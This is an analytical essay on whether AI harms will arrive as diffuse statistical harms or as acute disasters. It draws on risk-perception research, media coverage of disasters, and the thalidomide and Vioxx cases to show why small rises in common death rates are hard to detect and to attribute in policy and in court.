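# Will AI Harms Arrive as Tolerated Statistics or as Acute Disasters?

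## What separates a diffuse harm from an acute disaster

An explosion that kills a thousand people in one town in one day has the same death toll as a rise in air pollution that kills a thousand extra people across a country in a year, but governments, courts and newspapers tend to react to them very differently. An *acute disaster* is harm concentrated in one event with a known time, place and set of victims. A *diffuse harm* is spread over many people and a long time, and no single event in it stands out. The distinction matters for AI because governments are still working out their AI laws and reporting systems, and rules designed for acute disasters will work badly if the harm turns out to be diffuse.

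Other fields draw a similar line, though not always in the same place. *Disaster*, a glossary entry from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), classifies disasters by their onset: droughts, rising seas and epidemics emerge gradually, while earthquakes, chemical explosions and transport accidents come quickly. Two companion entries, *Extensive disaster risk* (UNDRR, 2017) and *Intensive disaster risk* (UNDRR, 2017), use frequency and severity instead, distinguishing recurring local floods from major earthquakes. In political science, *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) classifies crises by whether they begin and end quickly or slowly, and calls a threat that does both slowly a creeping crisis.

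The word "disaster" can describe either a diffuse or an acute harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an AI disaster as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. The effects may be immediate and local or widespread and lasting. A slow harm can therefore be a disaster under the OECD's definition, though not an acute one.

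### Four dimensions

The opening contrast bundles together four differences, and it helps to take them separately.

Concentration in time depends on when the harm occurs, which may be long after its cause. A chemical explosion kills within minutes. Builders who breathe in asbestos fibres over one summer may develop fatal cancers decades later, so even a brief exposure can cause deaths spread over many years.

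A harm is more concentrated in place and victims when it affects a larger share of some recognisable group. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, use air travel as an example. If 120 people are likely to die in a plane crash this year, they are 120 among the millions who fly. Once a plane with 120 passengers has crashed and killed everyone aboard, they are 120 out of 120. The number of deaths is the same, but the relevant group has shrunk to the victims. On this account, concentration is a continuum from a small risk spread over a whole population to certain death for every member of a group. Jenni and Loewenstein also point out that the choice of group is often a matter of framing. Deaths among the users of one chatbot would look scattered on a map of the country but clustered on the company's customer list.

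How easily a harm can be traced to its cause depends heavily on the *baseline rate*, meaning how often the outcome occurs without the suspected cause. If one person in a hundred dies each year, a town of 20,000 expects about 200 deaths a year, and a thousand deaths in one day would be obviously abnormal. A country of 60 million expects 600,000 deaths a year. A thousand more would raise that total by less than 0.2 percent, far less than a bad flu season can. An investigator also needs to know the *exposure*, meaning how many people, uses or miles gave the harm a chance to occur. Ten deaths among a thousand users of a product are alarming in a way that ten among ten million may not be. With AI, the direction of causation can also be unclear. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a user who becomes more isolated while using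 an assistant. The assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the isolation may have led the person to the assistant, or both.

Whether anyone can name the victims is a separate question. An *identified victim* is a particular, known person who has been harmed or is in danger. Jenni and Loewenstein's example is Jessica McClure, an eighteen-month-old who spent 58 hours trapped in a well in 1987 and whose family received over $700,000 in donations. A *statistical death* is detectable only as a rise in a death rate, so researchers can tell that something caused additional deaths but not which ones. In 1968, the economist Thomas Schelling contrasted a six-year-old girl who needs an operation with a "barely perceptible increase in preventable deaths" from deteriorating hospitals.

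Schelling was writing about deaths that had not happened yet, but the victims of some diffuse harms are identified later. A country can predict next year's road deaths fairly closely without knowing who will die, and by the end of that year the police have identified nearly every victim. Deaths from air pollution are also diffuse, but they almost always remain statistical even afterward, because a doctor usually cannot tell which heart attacks would have happened anyway.

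The four dimensions often go together, but the cases below show some of the ways a harm can be diffuse on one and acute on another. All but the last case are generic or invented.

| Case | Time | Place and victims | Cause | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plant explosion kills a thousand people | One day | One town | Plain | Known |
| Air pollution adds a thousand deaths | A year | A whole country | Visible only in rates | Unknown |
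| Road crashes | All year | A whole country | Usually plain in each crash | Known |
| A solvent slowly poisons a factory's workers | Years | One workforce | Obscure until someone compares them with other workers | Known |
| A payment network fails and costs millions of customers a few dollars each | One afternoon | A whole country | Plain | On file, though few customers feel like victims |
| Hurricane Maria | One storm, months of deaths | One island | Plain for the storm, obscure for many of the deaths | Mostly unknown |

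Hurricane Maria complicates the distinction between diffuse harms and acute disasters because it was sudden and visible, yet most of its deaths were identified only statistically. It struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017. The official death count stood at 64 until August 2018, when the governor raised it to 2,975, as DW (2018) reported. Researchers at George Washington University had compared the deaths recorded up to February 2018 with the number expected under normal circumstances. *GW Researchers* (2018), published by the university's own news service, GW Today, added that the team found gaps in how the island certified deaths.

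Research on industrial hazards also supports treating the dimensions of harm separately. *Managing Technological Hazards*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, lists five characteristics of extremely hazardous technologies. They include latency (asbestos), the potential for catastrophe (jumbo jets), and a persistent capacity to inflict harm everywhere (motor vehicles). A single scale from mild to severe would not show why each of these technologies is dangerous.

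A diffuse harm can also come to be treated as a crisis over time. Boin and colleagues recall that American politicians ignored AIDS for years, and that the Reagan administration began to define the epidemic as a full-blown health crisis only when the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. The epidemic was as diffuse after Hudson's death as before, but it now had an identified victim whom almost everyone recognised.

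### Incidents, near misses and warnings

In AI policy, an *incident* is a recorded event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Perset and Aranda's wider definition for the OECD covers any "event, circumstance or series of events" that leads to harm. They chose that wording partly so that several small incidents could together count as a serious one. A diffuse harm can therefore qualify, but someone has to notice a gradual harm before anyone can record it.

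A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The OECD paper classes near misses as hazards, its term for potential harm, and uses "incident" only for harm that has occurred. Anyone who sets up a reporting system has to decide whether to collect both. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) calls this choice "level of risk materialization" and lists it among seven dimensions on which such systems differ.

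In political science, a *focusing event* is a sudden, relatively rare event that harms a definable area or community, or reveals the possibility of such harm, and that becomes "known to policy makers and the public virtually simultaneously". Thomas Birkland published this definition in 1997, and he, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues use it in *During Disaster* (2021). The requirement of simultaneous knowledge does not depend on the size of the damage. COVID-19 had killed over two million people when DeLeo and colleagues wrote, yet they concluded that it did not meet the definition, because experts had expected a pandemic and the harm emerged slowly and in many places. Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will draw. Such events matter to theories of policy windows, the short periods in which a recognised problem, a ready solution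 and political will coincide.

A *warning shot* is an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future risk believable. It may be a near miss, or it may kill people. A near miss that a company keeps secret cannot be a warning shot for the public, because it does not change what the public believes.

### The argument for not waiting

With these terms in place, it is possible to state an argument about AI policy in four steps:

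1. Societies tolerate diffuse harms out of proportion to their size.
2. Acute disasters are what usually moves regulators.
3. Most harm from AI will be diffuse.
4. So policy that waits for a disaster will come late, and reporting built around events will miss most of the harm.

The claim about tolerance needs two kinds of evidence. Psychological experiments can hold the number of victims fixed and vary only how concentrated or identifiable they are. Histories of particular harms can show how many years passed between good evidence of a death toll and a serious response to it. The claim also depends on which disasters diffuse harms are compared with. A disaster that would kill 100,000 people and has a one percent chance of happening in any year has an expected toll of a thousand deaths a year, the same as in the pollution example, although in most years nobody dies. *Underprotection of Unpredictable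 Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones* (Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt, 2017) argues that societies usually take less care to protect people from this kind of rare event than from a steady, predictable toll. It attributes this to common methods that underestimate low probabilities and to the rational incentives decision-makers often have to treat such risks as smaller than they are. If this is right, diffuse harms are neglected only by comparison with disasters that have already happened, and disasters that have not happened yet may be neglected most. That would narrow the first step of the argument but do little to support the case for waiting.

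A list of famous laws that followed famous disasters is weak evidence that disasters prompt regulators to act. It leaves out the disasters after which nothing changed and the laws that passed without a disaster, and a fair test needs all three groups.

The claim that most AI harm will be diffuse is a forecast, so the evidence for it is less direct. It consists of incident databases, data on how people use AI systems and how that use affects them, and arguments about what more capable systems could do. Li and colleagues argue that repeated everyday use may do harm without any single clearly harmful event, but they offer this as a set of mechanisms to investigate and do not assume that repeated use is harmful. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies a similar idea of accumulation to the collapse of civilisation.

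Whether the forecast comes true may also depend on whether "most" refers to cases or deaths. Harms are *heavy-tailed* when the few largest events make up much of the total. If AI harms are heavy-tailed, nearly all cases could be small and scattered while one or two catastrophes cause most of the deaths.

The conclusion about reporting depends mainly on the forecast. If most of the harm involves no distinct event, a system that collects reports of events won't capture it, however regulators behave. The relevant evidence is what existing databases record and what other industries have learned to count. The conclusion about timing depends on all three earlier claims, and also on whether governments can write useful rules before they have seen the full harm. Evidence on that comes from comparing rules adopted early, including those that addressed the wrong problem, with rules adopted after a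 disaster.

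## Why dispersed deaths are tolerated more than concentrated ones

The argument for not waiting starts from the claim that societies tolerate diffuse harms more than their size warrants. Researchers have offered four main explanations: people sympathise more with an identified victim than with a statistic, they dread some hazards more than others, news outlets favour sudden events, and small organised groups tend to beat large scattered ones in politics. The sympathy explanation is the best known, but its experimental support has weakened substantially in recent years. The evidence on news coverage is stronger.

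### Sympathy for identified victims

Schelling's contrast between the girl who needs an operation and the deteriorating hospitals comes from an essay on how to value policies that save lives. Banzhaf (2014), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life*, credits the essay with introducing the term "value of statistical life" and with shifting the question from individual lives to risks. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $50 to lower their own chance of dying this year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $5 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so a statistical life in this group is worth $5 million. Nobody has to decide what a particular person's life is worth. Schelling hoped to avoid the moral dispute over that question, but Banzhaf thinks shifting to risks made the dispute more difficult.

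Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested whether people respond differently to an identified victim than to statistics about many victims. They paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter inviting a donation to Save the Children. One version gave facts about hunger in Africa, and the other had a photograph and short description of one little girl. People gave an average of $1.17 after reading the facts and $2.83 after seeing the girl. Another group first read a short lesson explaining that individuals move people more than statistics do. They gave an average of $1.26 after reading the facts and $1.36 after seeing the girl, so the lesson reduced giving to the girl but barely changed giving in response to the facts.

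Across the whole experiment, the choice of letter accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in giving. But the letters differed in several ways, since only one had a photograph, a story and a single child. Small and colleagues summarise a better-controlled test that Small and Loewenstein ran in 2003. Participants who had kept their money could give some to others who had lost theirs and whom they knew only by number. They gave more when the recipient's number had already been drawn than when it was about to be. People also gave more to a housing charity when its fundraising letter said a family "has been selected" than when it said one "will be selected", although neither version named the family.

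In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (2003), Small and Loewenstein judged that the best-supported cause of the effect was that people care more when the victims make up a larger share of the relevant group, as in Jenni and Loewenstein's plane-crash example.

Later attempts to replicate this work have mostly failed. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication of the Save the Children experiment, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, and records it as failed. They estimated the variation explained as zero to three decimal places, with an upper bound of 0.3 percent, a twentieth of the original figure. When researchers repeated a related experiment by Kogut and Ritov with 1,835 Americans, they found no detectable effect from naming and showing the sick children, or from appealing for one child rather than eight.

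Across 41 earlier studies, the pooled average correlation between identification and helping was already only 0.05. Maier and colleagues reanalysed those studies to correct for journals' preference for positive findings and got 0.002. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* objects that their statistical method averages in a model with no effect at all, which can pull a real effect toward zero. This criticism may be fair, but it does not explain why the new experiments found no effect.

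Neither of these replications varied only whether a victim had already been chosen, so the cleaner 2003 result could still hold. In the famous cases, Europeans quickly raised £275,000 for Ali Abbas, a boy wounded in the Iraq war, and donors gave more than $48,000 to rescue a dog adrift on a ship near Hawaii. But these cases are famous because they drew money, and nobody keeps a list of the named children whose appeals failed. They also had days of news coverage, which a letter in a student centre lacks.

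### Dread, unfamiliarity and signals

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described studies in which he and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on many characteristics. Most of the ratings reduced to two dimensions. "Dread" combined a perceived lack of control, fatal consequences, catastrophic potential and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. "Unknown risk" described hazards that were new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science or slow to show their effects. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted regulators to reduce it. Experts' judgments of risk followed expected annual deaths much more closely. In one comparison of 30 hazards, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth.

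Slovic also argued that an accident matters partly for what people infer from it. A train wreck may kill many people and cause little wider disturbance, because people understand trains and don't conclude that the next journey has become more dangerous. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can have enormous consequences if people take it as a sign that worse is coming. His main example was Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania reactor that partly melted down in 1979. The accident killed nobody at the time, but it brought the whole industry stricter regulation, higher costs and public opposition. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), which Slovic co-authored, built this idea into a wider framework to explain why risks that experts consider minor can have large effects on society and the economy.

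This explanation only partly matches the distinction between diffuse harms and acute disasters. Catastrophic potential is part of the dread dimension, which helps explain why plane crashes frighten people more than car crashes. But delay and invisibility raise a hazard's score on the unknown dimension, so Slovic's account predicts alarm about some diffuse harms, such as traces of a new pesticide in food. It predicts tolerance mainly for harms that are both diffuse and familiar. The evidence also mostly concerns attitudes in fairly small groups, and what people say they want is only one influence on regulators. Still, if the account is right, a minor accident with an unfamiliar AI system could cause more alarm than a much deadlier road accident.

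### What gets on the news

In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Eisensee and Strömberg compared about 5,000 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002 with the evening news on the main American networks. The networks covered about one disaster in ten. They then estimated how many deaths each kind of disaster would need to be as likely to get coverage as a volcanic disaster that killed one person, holding the country, date and number of people affected constant.

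| Kind of disaster | Share that the networks covered | Deaths needed for equal coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 |
| Fire | 14% | 12 |
| Storm | 14% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 674 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 |

The last figure is often quoted, and it is much less precise than it looks. The estimates imply that multiplying the deaths by ten adds about 14 percentage points to the chance of coverage. A food shortage starts 64 points behind a volcano, so it needs more than four and a half such multiplications to catch up. Moving the food-shortage estimate by one standard error, or ten points, changes the answer about fivefold, to roughly 7,500 in one direction or 200,000 in the other. The general ordering is more trustworthy than any one of the ratios. (Eisensee and Strömberg's own introduction attaches the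 40,000 figure to drought, but their detailed results give it to food shortages.)

More recent data show a similar bias. For *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026), Fetzer and Garg analysed 135 million articles from 466 outlets in 123 countries. Foreign coverage of the affected country rose by 7.4 percent in the three days after an earthquake, compared with 2.9 percent after technological disasters such as transport accidents and about 2 percent after wildfires. They found no consistent rise after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures. Coverage increased substantially once a disaster had killed more than about 20 people. A drought may have no clear first day, so a window of a few days is poorly suited to measuring its coverage, and widening the window to a week on either side does not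 really solve that. The flood result is harder to explain this way, and it suggests that a sudden start is not enough to make a disaster newsworthy.

Eisensee and Strömberg tested whether news coverage affects government aid by studying disasters that happened during the Olympic Games, which push disasters off the news without changing how badly the victims need help. A disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of receiving American relief. They also describe two storms of similar size in India. The first came in a quiet news period, the networks covered it, and the American ambassador declared it a disaster two days later, which released aid. The second, in May 1999, killed 278 people on the day of a school shooting near Atlanta and received no coverage or aid.

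But officials can learn of a disaster without news coverage. Droughts were among the disasters most likely to receive American relief, even though the networks covered only 4 percent of them. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that coverage raises the chance of relief by no more than about 16 percent on average, and by about 70 percent for disasters that make the news only when little else is happening. So coverage may affect relief more in marginal cases than in the largest disasters. Our World in Data's *Not all deaths are equal* (2017) points out that slow disasters leave the most time for prevention, but their slowness keeps them out of the news.

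### The organised few and the scattered many

Suppose a pollution rule would cost each of ten companies $20 million a year and be worth $10 a year to each of 50 million people. The public would gain $500 million a year and the companies would lose $200 million. Even so, each company has good reason to hire lobbyists, and hardly anyone will spend a day fighting for $10. Mancur Olson explained the general problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Members of a large group benefit from a campaign whether or not they help pay for it, so large groups tend to organise less than their shared interest would suggest.

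Statistical deaths make it harder for bereaved families to organize. The families of people killed in one explosion can find each other, hire a lawyer and meet a minister, but families who lost someone to a heart attack caused by pollution do not know that they belong to a group.

Legislatures do sometimes pass laws that protect scattered people at the expense of an organised industry, which is an obvious difficulty for the theory. James Q. Wilson discussed such laws in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), including American laws on car safety and clean air. He argued that they need a political entrepreneur, who speaks for people who have not organised and often uses a scandal or crisis to get their attention. An acute disaster can help the victims of a diffuse harm in this way. The evidence here is mostly reasoning and case histories, and it is hard to say how much of the difference in treatment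 comes from lobbying and how much from lack of interest.

### What governments pay to save a life

The best-known figures suggest that governments buy more expensive protection against diffuse harms than against disasters. If they cared less about diffuse harms, they should do the reverse, buying only the cheap measures against them while still buying expensive protection against disasters.

*Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published estimates of the cost per year of life saved for 587 measures in the United States, from vaccinations to factory emission limits. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention, and $2.8 million for the control of toxic substances. Among regulations, the median was $23,000 for the Federal Aviation Administration, which tries to prevent plane crashes,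 and $7.6 million for the Environmental Protection Agency, which deals mainly with diffuse harms.

These figures fit Slovic's unknown dimension better than they fit a general neglect of diffuse harms. People appear to get expensive protection from invisible chemicals with delayed effects. But a high cost can mean that a regulator cares a great deal, that the cheap measures are already in place, or that the measure is a bad one. Many of the measures in the collection were also only proposals. If an agency rejected a rule because it cost too much, the rule's cost doesn't show how much the government was willing to spend.

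In a 1996 follow-up study, Tengs and Graham calculated that the United States could save about 60,000 more lives a year by moving money from the least to the most cost-effective measures. Lisa Heinzerling and Frank Ackerman replied in 2002 that most of the environmental rules in the calculation had never taken effect, so there was no spending on them to move.

Discounting raises a separate problem, which affects diffuse harms most. Tengs and colleagues discounted future years of life at 5 percent a year. At that rate, a year of life saved 20 years from now counts as 0.38 of a year, which makes a rule against a slow carcinogen look 2.7 times as expensive as a rule that saves the same life today. Heinzerling made a similar complaint in 1998 about an older, widely quoted table that used a 10 percent rate, at which a 20-year delay multiplies the apparent cost by 6.7. Such figures also usually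 leave out nonfatal illnesses and environmental damage, both of which pollution rules can prevent.

The spending data therefore show large inconsistencies between hazards, but they don't show that governments always pay less to prevent diffuse deaths. The pattern probably holds better for familiar diffuse harms than for frightening ones.

### Whether the tolerance is a mistake

A person killed by pollution loses as much as a person killed by an explosion. If none of us knows which hazard might kill us, we should all prefer the policy that prevents the most deaths for the money. On this view, any difference in how society treats the two hazards wastes resources that could have saved lives. Loewenstein and Small recall, for example, that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans gave so much blood, although demand for it had not risen, that a large surplus went to waste.

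The three main replies are that people choose some risks, such as riding a motorcycle, and may be entitled to do so; that some dangerous activities also bring large benefits; and that a disaster can be evidence that worse ones may follow. Slovic made a related point in 1987. Ordinary people often know less than experts about how many people die, but their idea of risk includes legitimate concerns, such as fairness and control, that experts' calculations tend to leave out.

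Suppose diesel fumes kill 500 people a year in some country. Its fuel depots also kill 500 people a year on average, through one explosion every ten years that kills 5,000. Neither the people who breathe the fumes nor those who live near the depots chose the risk, so the first reply does not distinguish the two cases.

Diesel lorries have large benefits, and banning them might cost far more than $5 million for each life saved. But if exhaust filters would prevent 100 of the deaths at a cost of $2 million each, people who value a statistical life at $5 million should want the filters, however useful the lorries are. The benefits of the lorries can justify tolerating at most the 400 deaths that the filters wouldn't prevent.

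The value of the information depends on how well people already understand the depots. If a century of records shows an explosion about once a decade, people learn very little from the latest one. Spending $20 million per life saved on depot safety while refusing the filters would then clearly be a mistake, since the same money spent on filters would save ten times as many people from the fumes.

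Now suppose the depots are new. Officials think there is an 80 percent chance that they are fairly safe, with a 5 percent risk of an explosion in any year, and a 20 percent chance that they are dangerous, with a 30 percent risk. The average risk is 10 percent a year, so the expected toll is again 500 deaths a year. If a depot explodes in the first year, the chance that the depots are dangerous rises from 20 to 60 percent under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The expected toll doubles to 1,000 deaths a year. A measure that halves the risk of an explosion would now save 500 lives a year instead of 250, so it is reasonable to pay twice as much for it. If the explosion also showed that a fire could reach a large city, a much larger increase might be justified.

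So a strong reaction to an accident in an unfamiliar system can be sensible. A quiet first year should lower the expected toll to about 440, a smaller change than an accident would cause. Officials who treat a quiet year as proof of safety make the error that Lipsitch and colleagues warn about. The case for the filters is the same whether or not a depot has exploded, because they would still save 100 people a year at $2 million each.

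## Why a harm that raises a common rate is hard to trace to its cause

The officials in the diesel example knew how many people the fumes killed, but in reality someone has to work that number out, which is much harder when the same harm is already common. Thalidomide, a sedative, gave over 10,000 children birth defects so rare that individual doctors noticed them. Vioxx, a painkiller, probably caused around ten times as many cases of heart disease in the United States alone. But heart attacks are common, so it took large trials and studies of medical records to find the extra cases.

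### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in the late 1950s, and doctors soon prescribed it for morning sickness. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that the drug was sold in 46 countries. Its best-known effect was phocomelia, in which the long bones of a limb are shortened or missing. Without the drug, phocomelia occurs in about 0.6 of every 100,000 births, so a hospital that delivers 2,000 babies a year should see a case roughly once in 80 years. One hospital had no cases among more than 20,000 births in the 1950s, then four within a few months of 1961.

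In May 1961, the Sydney obstetrician William McBride delivered two babies, three weeks apart, with almost identical severe defects. He had seen nothing as bad in seven years of deliveries, according to EDSITEment, an educational site of the US National Endowment for the Humanities. In *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, Lenz and Knapp (1962) found a new pattern of defects in 0.17 percent of Hamburg's newborns, while other malformations had not increased.

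Teaching material from the University of Pittsburgh summarises the early comparisons. Forty-one of 46 mothers whose babies had the limb defects had taken thalidomide. Another German team found that 34 of 50 mothers of affected babies had taken it, compared with 2 of 90 other mothers. McBride followed 41 babies whose mothers had received the drug early in pregnancy, and 14 of them had limb defects, compared with 52 of 21,485 other babies born in the area. The *relative risk*, the rate among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed, was about 140. Forty-one babies is a small sample, but if half of the 14 cases had been mistakes, the relative risk would still have been about 70.

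The cases also followed thalidomide's sales. According to Sydney University Press, West Germany had thousands of affected babies and East Germany had none, while Canada had over 150 and the United States, where regulators had not approved the drug, had almost none. Doctors could identify the cause without knowing how many women had taken the drug. O&G Magazine's *Making headlines* puts the risk to a baby exposed during the critical weeks at 10 to 50 percent, a range that is wide partly because nobody could count the exposed babies who were born healthy.

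Vandenbroucke (2003), in *Thalidomide: an unanticipated adverse effect*, attributes the discovery of thalidomide's harm to how striking and rare the defect was. The discovery still took years. Two German doctors described the new type of malformation in 1960, and the drug stayed on sale in Britain until November 1961.

### Vioxx

Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) from May 1999 until 30 September 2004, and about 80 million people took it. Many were old and had arthritis, so if one of them had a heart attack, their doctor had no particular reason to suspect the drug.

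The first strong evidence came from VIGOR, a trial that Merck designed to study stomach damage. It assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to take either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) gives the full count as 20 heart attacks in the Vioxx group and 4 in the naproxen group, a relative risk of 5. But the trial had no placebo group, so its results could mean that Vioxx caused heart attacks, that naproxen prevented them, or both. Merck favoured the second explanation.

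Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, later combined the randomised trials in the order their results became available. By the end of 2000, there had been 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the relative risk was 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). In separate studies of patient records, naproxen appeared to reduce heart attacks by about 14 percent, far too little to explain a fivefold difference. Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn Vioxx several years earlier.

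The case against the naproxen explanation is good, but the trial evidence was weaker than the combined figure makes it look. More than 40 percent of the heart attacks came from one trial, VIGOR. In the trials that compared Vioxx with a placebo, the relative risk was 1.04, with an interval from 0.34 to 3.12, which is compatible with anything from a large benefit to a tripling of the risk.

A placebo trial called APPROVe finally settled the question. Merck was testing whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon in about 2,600 people. The Vioxx group had 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events and the placebo group had 26, a relative risk of 1.92 after adjusting for time in the trial. Topol (2004) complained in *Failing the Public Health* that the discovery had come "only by happenstance".

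Researchers could use medical records to estimate the risk in ordinary use. Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005), in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, used records from Kaiser Permanente, a large health provider in California. They estimated that serious heart disease was 1.59 times as likely in people taking Vioxx as in people taking celecoxib, a similar drug, and that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases in the United States.

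In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) tested whether two methods could have detected the harm from Vioxx (rofecoxib) sooner, using British doctors' records of heart attacks, strokes and heart failure. They first compared patients who had one of these events with similar patients who had not, and found that current users of Vioxx had a risk 18 percent higher than past users. When they instead compared each patient's prescriptions just before the event with the same patient's prescriptions in earlier months, the increase was 83 percent. The increase became statistically detectable after three years of sales with the first method and after two years with the second.

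Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, found a signal in European records as early as 2000. Both teams knew in advance which drug and which illness to examine, but a regulator in 2000 would not have known. The results also differed widely, at 18 percent and 83 percent, though they came from the same records. Moslemzadeh and colleagues point out that comparing patients with themselves exaggerates the risk when prescriptions are rising, as they usually are for a new drug.

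### How to count the extra cases

If a product multiplies a risk by some amount, the number of cases it adds is:

extra cases = exposed people × baseline rate × (relative risk − 1)

Dividing the extra cases by all the cases among exposed people gives the proportion that the product caused:

share of exposed cases due to the cause = (relative risk − 1) / relative risk

The number of people exposed and the baseline rate cancel out of the second formula. A product with a low relative risk can therefore cause a huge number of cases but only a small share of the total.

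| Evidence | Comparison | Relative risk | Share of exposed cases due to the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| McBride's thalidomide babies | Other births | About 140 | 99% |
| VIGOR | Vioxx with naproxen | 5.00 | 80% |
| APPROVe | Vioxx with placebo | 1.92 | 48% |
| Moslemzadeh and colleagues | Same patients at earlier times | 1.83 | 45% |
| Graham and colleagues | Vioxx with celecoxib | 1.59 | 37% |
| Moslemzadeh and colleagues | Current with past users | 1.18 | 15% |

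The VIGOR share assumes that naproxen did nothing to prevent heart attacks, so it is probably too high.

The first formula is easy to misuse. Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention that Vioxx could have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. That figure comes from multiplying 80 million users by the 16 extra events per 1,000 people in the APPROVe trial. But people in the trial took the drug for up to three years, while many ordinary patients took it for weeks or months. Vioxx added about 7 events per 1,000 people for each year of use in the trial. If the 80 million had taken it for three months on average, the same yearly rate would imply about 144,000 extra events, a ninth as many. An estimate therefore needs to account for how long people use a product as well as how many use it, and this also applies to a chatbot that some people open once and others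 use for hours a day.

### A hypothetical chatbot with 100 million users

Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, 10 in every 100,000 people die each year from some particular cause, and using the chatbot raises this risk by 3 percent. The number of users who die of this cause in a year then rises from 10,000 to 10,300. The chatbot has caused 300 deaths, as many as a large plane crash, but these are only about 3 percent of the total. For any one of the 10,300, with no other information, there is about a 97 percent chance that the person would have died that year anyway.

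The 300 extra deaths would stand out from random variation if researchers knew exactly how many deaths to expect. Random variation in a count of this kind is roughly the square root of the count, so a total of 10,000 typically varies by about 100 in either direction.

Comparing death rates between people who use a chatbot and people who don't would not show whether the chatbot caused deaths, because the two groups differ in other ways. Suppose a high-risk group, whose members are four times as likely as everyone else to die of a particular cause, makes up 10 percent of non-users and 12 percent of users. The death rate from that cause would then be 4.6 percent higher among users even if the chatbot were harmless, which would look like 460 extra deaths for every 10,000 expected. If the high-risk group made up only 8 percent of users, a chatbot that raised the risk by 3 percent would appear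 to lower it by about 2 percent. Data on a billion users would shrink random variation to about 0.3 percent of total deaths but would not reduce the 4.6 percent error.

Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as age or a previous diagnosis. For an effect of 3 percent, though, they would need to measure nearly everything else that affects the outcome, including loneliness and distress, which may change with use. Li and colleagues recommend following the same people over time, with suitable comparison groups.

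A randomised trial would remove the bias, since chance would decide who used the chatbot. But it would need about 180 million people in each group for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3 percent rise in such a rare outcome. APPROVe needed only 2,600 people because the events it counted were about 80 times as common and Vioxx nearly doubled their rate. A trial of chatbots could instead measure something more frequent, such as symptoms of depression, but researchers would then have to estimate how many deaths a change in symptoms implies.

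If the same 300 deaths took a form that normally occurs once a year among 100 million people, there would be 301 cases instead of one, and the chatbot would have caused 99.7 percent of them. Selection could explain the increase only if users were already about 300 times as prone to this kind of death as other people. Even ten cases in a year would be suspicious without a trial, because the odds of getting that many by chance are less than one in a million.

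### The courts and the doubling of risk

In a report on diagnosing thalidomide damage, the World Health Organization (2014) describes how Ralph Edwards, a drug safety specialist, distinguished between whether a drug can cause an effect, whether it does, and whether it did in a specific person. The Vioxx trials showed that the drug could and did cause harm, but not whether it had harmed a specific person.

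In most civil cases, claimants have to show that the defendant more likely than not caused their injury (a probability above 50 percent). Among people who were exposed to a product and became ill or injured, the share of cases due to the product passes 50 percent when exposure more than doubles the risk, so many American courts look for studies that show at least a doubling. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a federal appeals court ruled against two families in 1995 because they had no adequate evidence that Bendectin, another drug for morning sickness, more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

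The rule protects companies from paying for injuries they probably did not cause, but it treats nearly identical products very differently. At a relative risk of 1.9, a company is responsible for 47 percent of the cases and pays for none, while at 2.1 it is responsible for 52 percent and may have to pay for all of them. The estimates are rarely precise enough to support such a sharp cutoff. APPROVe's 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.19 to 3.11, and depending on which trial a court preferred, it could find either that Vioxx very probably caused a patient's heart attack or that it slightly more likely did not.

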